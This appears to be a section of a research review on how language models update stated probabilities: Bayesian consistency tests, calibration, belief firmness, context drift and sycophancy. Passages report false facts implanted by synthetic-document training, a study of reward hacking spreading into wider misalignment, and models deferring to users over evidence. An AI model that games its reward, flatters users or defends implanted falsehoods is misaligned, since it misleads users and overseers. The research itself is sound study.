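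In the last test, which used conflicting evidence, Igoe and colleagues took a supporting result and made a contrary copy by reversing the direction of the effect. They then compared a model's update when it saw both results with the sum of its updates when it saw each alone. The two differed by 0.26 dB for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.55 dB for Claude Opus 5, and 7.54 dB for Qwen3 without reasoning. A small difference need not be a mistake, because weights of evidence add up exactly only when the results are independent given the hypothesis, and a careful reader who saw opposite results from what looks like the same experiment might distrust both. But it is hard to see how that could explain a gap of 7.54 dB, which is more than a Bayes factor of 5.

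### Good rankings with bad scores

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. Half of the hypotheses in EDB-Bio are true, so always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.288, so both did worse than that. Yet given one true and one false hypothesis chosen at random, Opus 5 would give the true one the higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%.

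These results are compatible because ranking depends only on which probability is higher. Suppose a model gives every true hypothesis 0.30 and every false one 0.10. Its ranking is perfect, but its Brier score is (0.70² + 0.10²) / 2 = 0.25, no better than always answering 0.5. The frontier models had a milder version of this problem. They separated true hypotheses from false ones to some extent, but their probabilities were generally too low.

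The low numbers may have been sensible. Only about 9% of measurements in the original drug data show a significant effect, and cancer cells need the gene in about 10% of gene and cell-line pairs. A biologist who didn't know that half of the benchmark's statements were true would also start low. The catalogue of genetic variants, by contrast, consists mostly of positive findings, and Opus 5 scored 0.202 on it, better than the constant answer. Telling the models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration a little but made their rankings worse.

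A simple correction removed most of the problem. The researchers used half of the hypotheses in each field to fit two numbers, one that stretches a model's log odds and one that shifts them, and then applied both to the other half. Claude Opus 5's Brier score fell from 0.277 to 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.288 to 0.206, while their rankings barely changed. So the models' answers contained useful information, but their stated probabilities were on the wrong scale. The correction requires past cases with known outcomes, which a new field of research may not have.

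### What training on a scoring rule repaired

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their actual credence. The payment for rain forecasts in the previous section is an example, and Igoe and colleagues used the same formula to train Qwen3. The reward was 1 − (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. They trained one version that answers directly and another that reasons first. A third version, the classifier, computes a probability from the network's internal activity instead of writing one, and they trained it with a different proper rule. The three models are together called Ibis0.

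| Model | Brier score | True hypothesis ranked higher | Effect of coming first | Error in combining conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 50% | none | none |
| Qwen3, direct | 0.334 | 66% | +0.69 dB | 7.54 dB |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 70% | +0.20 dB | 2.87 dB |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 74% | −0.03 dB | 0.26 dB |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% | −0.27 dB | 1.55 dB |
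| Ibis0, direct | 0.193 | 77% | +0.18 dB | 0.94 dB |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 73% | −0.27 dB | 0.98 dB |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 82% | +1.01 dB | 4.16 dB |

Training greatly improved calibration. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.31 for the direct version of Qwen3 to 0.03 for the direct version of Ibis0. That version was also the only model whose updates were about the right size, with a slope of 0.89 and a margin of error that included 1. The slope excludes the 68% of updates in which the model repeated its previous answer. Repeating an answer is often correct, since most of the evidence in the drug data is inconclusive.

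Better forecasts did not always mean better use of evidence. The classifier had the best Brier score and the best ranking, but its slope was only 0.41, and sampling noise can't explain that because the classifier doesn't sample. The order of the evidence also affected it more than it affected any other model. It made some of its best forecasts without the evidence. On genetic variants, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.73 before reading anything, and reading 16 items of evidence raised that average by only 0.05. Neighbouring variants often carry nearly the same signal, so the classifier could have learned much of what it needed from related cases in training.

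What the models learned also transferred only partly to new fields. When the researchers trained a classifier on two of the fields and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Even the calibration figure may overstate what transferred, because half of the hypotheses were true in every field, and a model that had learned only this proportion would look better calibrated in a new one.

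When Ibis0 answered directly, it was no better than other models at choosing which experiment to look at next. A separate program did better by using the classifier's probabilities to calculate the expected reduction in uncertainty from each candidate. The first experiment it chose reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits, compared with at most 0.062 for any model that chose directly. This comparison favours the program, because the researchers measured the reduction with the same classifier. When they instead measured the probability given to the correct answer, the program only slightly outperformed Claude Opus 5.

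### Consistency with a model's own likelihoods

Another way to find the warranted change is to take the Bayes factor from the model itself. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this with short texts such as one in which a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers" and then names a favourite author. The researchers looked up how likely a model was to continue with "Jane Austen" or "William Shakespeare", with and without the remark. They also looked up how likely the remark was once the speaker had named either author. For two options c₁ and c₂ and a remark x,

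expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

By Bayes' theorem, the expected and observed updates should be equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between them, calculated here over 6,460 combinations of options, remarks and earlier conversation. Comparing two authors at a time avoids having to list every author the speaker could have named.

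All the models had positive coefficients, and larger models generally had higher ones. The smallest GPT-2 model scored 0.48, and a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters scored 0.74. The coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. An earlier comparison had found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that that comparison's measure, which was based on the size of errors, penalised models for more confident predictions.

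The BCC has the opposite weakness, because a correlation does not measure the size of updates. A model that always updated exactly half as much as it should would still score a perfect 1. Every model updated too little. In the ten models for which the paper lists figures, observed updates rose by only 0.30 to 0.48 for each unit of expected update. Imran and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they suspect it has to do with the remarks being far less likely as text than the names.

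These models underreacted while those in EDB-Bio overreacted, but the models, tasks and standards were different. Suppose a model's own likelihoods imply a move of 10 dB, the model moves by 5 dB, and the outcomes justify only 3 dB. It has underreacted relative to its own likelihoods and overreacted relative to the outcomes. A model with a high BCC can therefore still be badly wrong about what counts as evidence for what.

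The study also included only models with up to about 15 billion parameters and no training after pretraining. The trend is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about current chatbots, which are usually much larger and have had extensive further training.

### Confirming, conflicting and irrelevant text

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested a simpler requirement, which concerns only the direction of the change. Evidence that confirms a claim should raise its probability, evidence that disconfirms it should lower it, and irrelevant text should leave it alone. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions, with and without accompanying text, and had the models state how confident they were in their answers. These were the averages for science questions:

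| Accompanying text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 92.5% |
| Correct supporting passage | 94.3% | 98.6% |
| Supporting passage plus contradictions of it | 94.5% | 97.7% |
| Passage with its statements made false | 82.7% | 87.5% |
| Passage about another question | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Both models stated higher confidence when given a supporting passage, as they should. False passages had a less consistent effect, and only the fall in GPT-4o's confidence was statistically significant. Adding contradictions to a correct passage made almost no difference. A passage about another question should have had no effect, but it lowered confidence more than a false passage did. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models followed the rule for confirming evidence but not the rules for disconfirming or irrelevant evidence.

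The conclusion about disconfirming evidence is the weaker of the two negative findings, because each model rated its confidence in the answer it had just given, and a false passage could change that answer. On arithmetic problems, false worked solutions raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. It probably copied the false solutions and treated them as correct, which would mean that it responded to the evidence but accepted it too readily. In EDB-Bio, where the hypothesis stays fixed, the models did lower their probabilities after contrary results.

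In newer tests, models still tend to keep earlier conclusions despite contrary evidence. *DERELAB* (2026) used problems in which general rules have exceptions, and found a significant bias of this kind in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type. The bias nearly disappeared when Qwen3-32B used extended reasoning. Models can also give up a conclusion too easily. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) found that they tend to change their answers after someone withdraws a piece of supporting evidence, even when the remaining evidence still justifies the original answer.

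The finding about irrelevant text is more reliable, although the effect depends on the text's subject. When Kim and colleagues used text from a different field, such as arithmetic solutions next to a science question, confidence stayed closer to its original level. Irrelevant text may therefore affect a model's confidence more when it looks relevant. Both models are now old, and irrelevant text may affect stronger ones less.

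### Whether conditioning applies to language models

Hofweber and colleagues argue that conditioning does not yet apply to language models. People get evidence by perceiving the world or learning from others, and it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. They also argue that a model's beliefs change because someone retrains or edits it, not because the model responds to reasons. The new beliefs ought to be coherent, but on this view the change itself is neither rational nor irrational.

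The point about training concerns a model's weights, and most of these experiments did not change them. Between the fifth and sixth items of evidence in EDB-Bio, only the context changed. Even when training does change the weights, the change need not come entirely from outside the model. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small models on an artificial language that could only describe the order of 200 objects. The models' credences were inconsistent at first, but became more coherent as the models trained on text they had generated themselves. When the researchers introduced a new fact, this self-training adjusted related beliefs roughly as conditioning requires. Without self-training, the models' beliefs did not stay coherent in the same way. These results may not carry over to commercial models, which are trained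 on far more complex language. Hofweber and colleagues report that, in a model trained from scratch on partly artificial data, present methods of updating beliefs fell far short of the Bayesian ideal.

It is harder to assess whether text in a chat works as evidence for a model. Hofweber and colleagues count learning from others as a source of evidence for people, and reading a laboratory result in a chat looks much like that. The models in EDB-Bio also adjusted their stated probabilities in the right direction when given such results, as one would expect if the text worked as evidence. But good updating doesn't show how a model does it. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes a mathematical result in which an ideal predictor does Bayesian inference on the text in its context. The result depends on specific assumptions about the training data, so it doesn't show that models do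 the same with ordinary prompts.

However, the experiments may not need conditioning, which is about how one believer changes its mind over time. In EDB-Bio, the researchers compared the model's answer to a prompt containing five items with its answer to a new prompt containing six, rather than asking it to revise an earlier credence. Imran and colleagues likewise used separate instances for the prior, the likelihood and the posterior. These tests check whether a model's probabilities with and without the evidence are consistent with each other, which is a question about Bayes' theorem and coherence. Hofweber and colleagues accept coherence as a norm for models trained to be truthful, but not for purely pretrained ones such as those Imran and colleagues tested. On their view, the BCC describes how those models behave but does not show how rational they are.

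Models may not revise their credences step by step even within one conversation. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) trained a model to make recommendations from a series of feedback messages, then restricted which messages it could use at each step. When the model could use only the latest feedback and what it had already worked out, its agreement with the Bayesian answer fell by 28%. When it could look back at all the feedback at the end but could not build up its answer along the way, agreement fell by 16%. The model seems to have worked out its answer mostly from all the evidence at once, a method that can still produce the right probability.

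The objection does show why it is hard to decide how far a model should change its probability. Text in a context may be a true report, a piece of fiction or an attempt to mislead, and the right change depends on which it is. Suppose a barometer falls before 80% of rainy days and 40% of dry ones, so that a reliable report of a fall doubles the odds of rain. Now suppose there is an even chance that someone made the report up, and that made-up reports mention a fall 60% of the time whatever the weather. The report is then 70% likely before rain and 50% likely before a dry day, so the Bayes factor drops from 2 to 1.4. A model that started with a 70% probability of rain should go up to 77%, rather than the 82% that a reliable report would justify.

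A small update may therefore be a reasonable response to a doubtful source. Doubt does less to justify a large one. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) presents a theory in which someone who suspects that a signal may be uninformative will underreact to surprises in every experiment, but no kind of doubt produces overreaction in all of them. Researchers can reduce this doubt by telling the model where the evidence comes from. The prompts in EDB-Bio explained how the laboratories had made each kind of measurement and what result would support the hypothesis, so a model had good reason to treat the summaries as real findings.

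## How firmly a stated belief is held

A stated probability does not reveal how much new evidence it would take to change it. Suppose one observer has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen it land heads twenty times in forty. If both started out treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, then after k heads in n tosses each should put the chance of heads on the next toss at

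p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

That is 2/4 for the first observer and 21/42 for the second, so both say 0.50. One more head moves the first to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second only to 22/43, or about 0.51. In the terms of the previous section, the same head has a Bayes factor of 1.5 for the first observer and about 1.05 for the second, because the second already knows the coin well. The two have the same credence, but the second holds it more firmly. Likewise, a model could give the right probability now but change it too much or too little when it gets new evidence.

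### Measuring firmness in tosses

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured firmness, which they call weight, in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They first gave each model a belief about a coin in one of six ways. Four used text: a record of tosses in order, a summary giving only the number of heads and tails, a source's report that heads had a certain probability, and an instruction to assume that probability. The other two changed the network's internal activity directly. An ideal observer would treat a record and its summary alike, because the order of the tosses carries no information about the coin.

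The researchers then read the belief in two ways. The continuation is the probability the model gives to heads as the next item in the sequence. The estimate is its answer to a question, either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how likely heads is on the next toss. Finally, they added new tosses, usually sixteen with either 25% or 75% heads, and took the reading again. Comparing many such cases gives two slopes, a and S:

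probability afterwards = c + a × (share of heads in the old evidence) + S × (share of heads in the new tosses)

The slope a measures how much of the old belief remains, and S measures how strongly the model responds to the new tosses. If there are m new tosses, the firmness of the old belief is

w = m × a / S

An ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w = 64, the number of tosses behind the earlier belief. When Qwen3.5-397B read a summary of 64 tosses and was asked for the expected number of heads, it had a = 0.23 and S = 0.42, so w was only about 9. A model that pulls all its answers towards 50% shrinks a and S in the same proportion, which leaves w unchanged.

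The table gives the firmness of beliefs based on 64 tosses for five of the models, all answering without a reasoning trace.

| Model | Record, heads in next 100 | Summary, heads in next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
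| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, 64 tosses carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when given as a record and 9 to 151 when given as a summary. Larger models were no better, with figures off by an average factor of 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest. Some figures were too high and others too low, so a fixed correction like the one that repaired most of the poor calibration in EDB-Bio would not work here. These errors are a practical problem for memory systems that replace a long record with a summary, because the summary can preserve a model's answer while altering how readily the model changes it.

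The wording of the question mattered too. When a source had stated the chance of heads, sixteen new tosses did not change Llama-3.1-8B's answer about the next 100 tosses. When the question was about the next toss, the source's report carried as much weight as 54 tosses. The choice of readout could even determine whether a belief showed up. Llama-3.1-8B's continuation followed a record of 64 tosses closely (a slope of 0.74, where 1 is perfect) but hardly changed with a source's report (0.01). Its estimate of heads in the next 100 tosses followed the source's report almost perfectly (0.99) but hardly changed with the record (0.02).

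Reasoning removed most of these errors. When three of the models wrote a reasoning trace first, they usually wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then treated a belief based on 64 tosses as if it were based on 58 to 67, whether they had read a record or a summary. The answers followed the written counts even when these were wrong. In 183 of Qwen3.8-27B's traces, a miscount changed the implied answer, and in 179 of these the model gave the answer that matched the miscount.

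Leading commercial models also did much better, though not perfectly. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off, held both kinds of belief with a firmness of 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5, which always reasons, held both with a firmness of 66. GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning, gave a record slightly more weight than it warranted (67 to 72) but gave a summary only 39 to 49.

### Stored firmness or repeated reading

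Li and colleagues propose that the open models keep an answer without the evidence behind it. The network computes its answer anew from the text each time it is asked a question, and how firmly it holds the belief depends on that computation. A summary gives its total as a number, and a model that answers immediately may use the proportion of heads and neglect the total. Writing out the counts would then help because the new total would appear in the text that the answer depends on.

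The two tests that bypass text provide some support. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the researchers took the average difference in internal activity between records with 75% and 25% heads and added it to the network at the end of a record. This technique, called steering, changed the continuation about as much as a real difference in the record would have. After sixteen new tosses, however, at most 12% of the change remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen, compared with 42% and 43% for real records. A passage of the same length about a town library left the change in place, so the extra text alone did not explain why the new tosses reduced it. In the second test, copying the internal activity from the end of a 64-toss record into an 8-toss record did not make the model's belief any firmer.

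A third experiment hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from everything after the record. Llama-3.1-8B had processed the last 16 tosses with all the earlier ones in view, so a running count stored at those tosses would have remained available. But the firmness of the belief fell from 14 tosses to 4.

It would count against the re-reading account if part of the network's activity carried firmness from one context to another, or if firmness survived when the record was hidden. Tests found neither, but they could have missed a count spread across the whole record, since hiding a toss also hides whatever the network has stored at that position. Qwen3.8-27B is an exception. After sixteen tosses, 40% of a steered change remained, compared with 29% of a real difference between records. If firmness comes only from re-reading, a belief with no text behind it should not be that firm. Three-quarters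 of this model's layers carry a running internal state forward instead of looking back at earlier text, so the account may apply only to models of the more usual design. However, one such model is not enough to tell whether the design is the cause.

### Drift as the context fills up

In a long conversation, a model has to pick out the evidence from other text, and keep some beliefs while revising others. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) tests this with puzzles about discovering a rule or finding the fault in a circuit. The possible answers are limited, so a program can calculate exactly what the model should believe after each turn. The test can therefore distinguish failures to keep a belief, to update one and to ignore irrelevant text. Several models had severe problems when used without special training or help.

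Most long conversations have no such answer key. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, gave them a task that filled the context, then asked again. In some tasks, another model debated them or spent ten rounds trying to persuade them. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 risky requests that one model would answer and another would refuse. In others, models read political books and documents of up to 80,000 words or researched the same subjects online, then answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control. The researchers also had the models make choices that implied a position, such as which tool to use for a job.

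The table shows the percentage of stated views that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion column is for a persuader who relied on facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 / 41 | 73 / 43 | 14 / 10 | 2 / 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 / 40 | 27 / 38 | 18 / 18 | 11 / 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44 / 24 | 38 / 25 | 12 / 9 | 10 / 8 |
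| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27 / 23 | 11 / 25 |

Under persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 made most of the changes to their stated views in the first few rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. Research changed stated views less than reading did, perhaps because the research program kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts.

A good argument about a moral dilemma is a reason to change one's mind, so these changes are not all mistakes. Nobody knows how far each argument should have moved a model, but some comparisons within the study suggest that many of the changes were unwarranted. GPT-5 changed 73% of its views when the persuader offered facts, 64% when the persuader cited the support of high-status people, and between 61% and 66% for appeals to values, social norms or empathy. Endorsements can be evidence, and empathy may be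 relevant to a moral question, but it would be surprising if all five kinds of appeal gave almost equally good reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished more between kinds of appeal, changing 27% of its views for facts and 15% for endorsements.

Reading conservative texts moved GPT-5's answers a net 7.2 percentage points in the conservative direction, and reading progressive texts moved them a net 1.4 points in the progressive direction. Yet about 14% of its answers changed, so most of the changes must have cancelled out. Texts that lean one way give little reason to move in both directions, and some of the changes against a text's lean may be only chance differences between samples.

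Geng and colleagues tested whether relevant information caused the shifts by blanking out the sentences in six of the texts that were closest in meaning to each of ten survey topics. The shifts did not consistently get smaller. Grok 4 still changed its answer in 90% of cases with 200 sentences missing from each conservative text. The researchers conclude that the general slant of a text matters more than what it says about the topic, which would make many of the shifts unwarranted. However, a book-length case for limited government can give reasons to oppose gun control without mentioning guns, and the blanking would have left such reasons in place. Grok 4 also changed its answer in 90% of cases when given only those 200 sentences, so almost any large part of a conservative text seems to have been enough to change its answers on these topics.

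### Facts implanted by training

Text in a context competes with whatever text comes next, whereas training changes the network's weights, so one might expect training to produce firmer beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that it can. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, and compared three methods. The first was a prompt written to be as convincing as possible, and the second was a direct edit to the weights associated with the fact. The third was training on 40,000 synthetic documents that treat the fact as true, such as invented news articles and textbooks, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

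One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether this belief carried over to related tasks, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models that had learned their false facts from a prompt or from synthetic documents generally used them in such tasks, while directly edited models mostly did not.

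The researchers challenged the models in three ways. They warned the model that its recent training had included something false and told it to answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the fact for four turns. Models prompted with the fact often abandoned it, but models trained on the documents usually kept it and often tried to convince Claude that it was true. Asking a similarly trained Qwen3-32B to reason for longer made almost no difference.

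The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, rather than the correct inverse square law, used the false law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether the model "believed" the law depended on the task, much as the coin beliefs depended on the readout.

A model can sometimes reasonably keep a belief that an opponent disputes. Thousands of agreeing documents would be strong evidence if they were independent, and a model that has learned from them has some reason to trust them over one critic. But the warning about false training was true and directly undermined that evidence. The model's confidence in the false fact should have fallen considerably, but it fell only slightly.

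Passing these tests does not guarantee that an implanted belief will affect what a model learns later. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, or earning credit for a task by exploiting flaws in how a program marks it. Models that learn to do this in training can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Telling a model during that training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this wider misbehavior. The researchers tried to prevent it in advance with about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws.

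Llama 3.3 70B passed the usual tests for holding the belief. It spoke well of reward hacking, maintained this view in debate and approved of its own hacks. But when it later learned to hack, it became more misaligned than a model that had never been given the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

A different set of documents, which stated that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences, did have the intended effect. After learning to hack, the model based its answers to ethical questions on consequences more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that synthetic documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested one model in one training environment, so this explanation is tentative. Still, a model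 that defends a belief under questioning may not apply it when learning something new.

### Core beliefs

Some beliefs should be very hard to change. So much else depends on 2 + 2 = 4 that a clever argument against it is far more likely to be wrong than right, even if nobody can find the mistake. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether language models hold any beliefs this firmly, using eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. They tried to talk each model out of five propositions: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

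None of their challenges offered evidence against the proposition itself. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing, exploited its earlier concessions, or criticised its way of arguing. A model "capitulated" if it endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgement about the true one.

Appeals to friendship were enough to make the older models give in, typically within three to eight turns. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals. The researchers then argued to these models that a system has no right to reject any claim if it cannot check its own reasoning without relying on that reasoning. If this failed too, they attacked the model's habits of argument. They eventually found ways to make every model give in.

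The sceptical argument gives some reason for doubt, but it applies equally to every belief, including a round Earth and the argument's own premises. A model could have admitted that it had no answer and kept its belief anyway, but Sokol and colleagues report that no model did so at the point where it capitulated. Models kept the belief while they had replies and gave it up when they ran out, as people might with a disputed claim. Oddly, Llama by contrast kept its implanted false belief about a baking temperature through four turns of factual objections. The two studies used different models and measures, but they suggest that whether a belief survives a conversation depends heavily on the kind of pressure, as well as on how well supported the belief is.

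The study gives little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. The researchers kept escalating until a model gave way, and giving way in one run out of five was enough to count. Suspending judgement counted the same as declaring that the Earth is flat. The researchers did not test people with the same conversations, so the results do not establish a difference between models and humans.

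It is also unclear how many of the models had changed their beliefs in any sense. The researchers demanded sincere agreement in their prompts and excluded openly hypothetical answers, but a model can play along without saying so. After agreeing that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described the Sun as a lamp circling the ceiling of a vast room, which reads more like a story than a revised belief.

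## How opinions and a model's own earlier answers change its stated beliefs

Much of what a model reads in a conversation is opinion offered without data or argument, but an opinion can still be evidence. Suppose a model gives a claim a credence of 0.90, and a source that is right 60% of the time says the claim is false. The source would say this 40% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so the Bayes factor is 2/3. The odds fall from 9:1 to 6:1, and the credence should fall to about 0.86. The model should therefore give the same answer with slightly less confidence.

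Sycophancy means moving towards a user's view more than the user's statement justifies as evidence. To measure it, researchers need to estimate how strong that evidence was, as well as count how often a model changes its answer to agree with users, because some of those changes may be justified.

### Hints from professors, friends and dogs

It is easy to estimate how much a hint should change a model's belief when the source's accuracy is stated. Suppose a source answers four-option questions correctly a share r of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. The Bayes factor for the option it names is then 3r / (1 − r). If r is 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, the factor is 1 and the hint should have no effect. If r is below 25%, the hint is evidence against the option.

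Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested small reasoning models with two to three billion parameters. They added a hint to exam questions, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", or attributed it to the user's friend or dog, and sampled hundreds of answers with and without it. On average, a hint raised the log odds of the named option by about the same amount whether that option's probability without the hint was near 10% or near 90%. An ideal observer's log odds would also shift by a constant amount in response to a source of fixed reliability.

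The size of the models' shift toward an option named by a source did not match the source's reliability. Professors had the most influence, but friends had hardly more influence than dogs. In two of the models, the odds of the named option still rose substantially when the prompt said that the source was right 25% of the time, or never. Warnings not to trust the source reduced the effect but did not remove it. The models lowered the odds of an option when a hint said that option was wrong, which suggests that they could follow a negative hint but failed to work out what a source's bad record implies.

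### Users against other sources

The dog's influence is hard to explain as an attempt to please anyone. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that deference to users is mostly one case of a wider tendency to revise answers in response to whatever is in the context. They gave Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim that a wrong option was right. To make the claim convincing, they used the wrong option that another model picked as the most plausible.

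The models followed such claims from every kind of source. They followed users more often than unnamed third parties, and followed experts, reference works and lookup tools far more often than users. They also adopted claims more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer chose the source's option more often than the user's.

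The researchers then varied the audience. They told a model either that the user would see its answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases, although separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the answers. This counts against the idea that models give in to please the user. It is not decisive, because both prompts also said that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have weakened any tendency to please in both cases.

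If deference to users is part of a general habit, a model that resists users may also resist people it should listen to. Shapira and colleagues found this pattern in a test where the model had first got half of the questions wrong, and the added claim on those named the right answer.

| Model | Adopted a user's claim | Adopted a credible source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
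| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A test of sycophancy alone would rank Opus 5 far ahead. But Opus 5 also rejected most of the good corrections, and it distinguished less between the two kinds of source, with a gap of 6 percentage points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. When the researchers told a model to resist users' suggestions, it also followed credible sources less, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). Opus 5 may have resisted both kinds of source because it was surer of its first answers, but that can't explain why the same model followed both less after being told to resist users.

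The researchers tested whether the two behaviours share a mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights are public. They collected 512 cases in which each model had given in to a user, estimated which weights contributed most to those answers, and set 1,000 of them, out of billions in each network, to zero. The models became less sycophantic, even on new questions and new kinds of pressure, and they did about as well as before at reading, recalling facts and writing code. They also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, including when those sources corrected a mistake.

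When the researchers repeated the selection using only cases of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. This overlap is substantial but well below the 70% to 85% they found when they repeated the original selection with different examples, so it may be possible to reduce one behaviour without the other.

### Whether sycophancy is a search for approval

The more common explanation of sycophancy is that models learn it in training. People tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, and the programs that developers train to predict those ratings also tend to score such replies higher. Training on these ratings therefore rewards agreement even when the user is wrong, and many researchers conclude that models learn to seek approval.

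The claim that models defer to gain approval could be about how they came to defer or about what they respond to now. The experiments with sources and audiences mainly test what they respond to now, and a model that learned to defer because it earned approval could keep deferring when there is none to gain. Guo and colleagues illustrated how this could happen with a small artificial network, which they rewarded equally for following an informative source and a useless one. Afterwards, the network still responded more to the informative source, but it had also learned to follow the useless one to a substantial degree. Rewarding agreement can therefore make a model give too much weight to claims in general.

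The approval view better explains one finding, that a user's bare opinion moved the frontier models more than a stranger's even though nothing in the prompt made the user better informed. The updating view also doesn't cover everything that people call sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the weights behind factual deference also lead models to overpraise users' work or endorse their moral views. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) similarly reports that flattery and group agreement act through different internal pathways. For factual questions, the evidence favours the view that models tend to overweight claims in general, with a smaller additional effect when the claim comes from the user.

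### Measuring the extra pull

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for measuring how much more a model's answer shifts when an opinion comes from the user rather than from someone else. A model reads some evidence and states a probability. It gives a second probability after reading that a named person believes the outcome will occur, and a third with "I believe" in place of the name. The change from the first answer to the second measures the effect of anyone's opinion, and the change from the second to the third measures the added effect of the opinion being the user's. The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether it was acceptable in a particular country, so the method works for questions without an answer key.

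The table gives both changes in log odds, where 0.69 is a doubling of the odds.

| Model | Anyone's opinion | Extra for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, retrained | 0.66 | 0.12 |

Most of the shift in GPT-4o mini's answers was a response to hearing any opinion, whether or not it was the user's. A test without the middle condition would have counted that shift as sycophancy. The small Llama models ignored the named person and followed the user. The last row shows a version trained to repeat the answers that best fitted Bayes' theorem, regardless of who had voiced an opinion. It lost most of the extra weight it gave to users' opinions but started to follow everyone else's. When the researchers sampled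 five answers per question, the same training increased the total effect of a user's opinion from 0.51 to 0.77.

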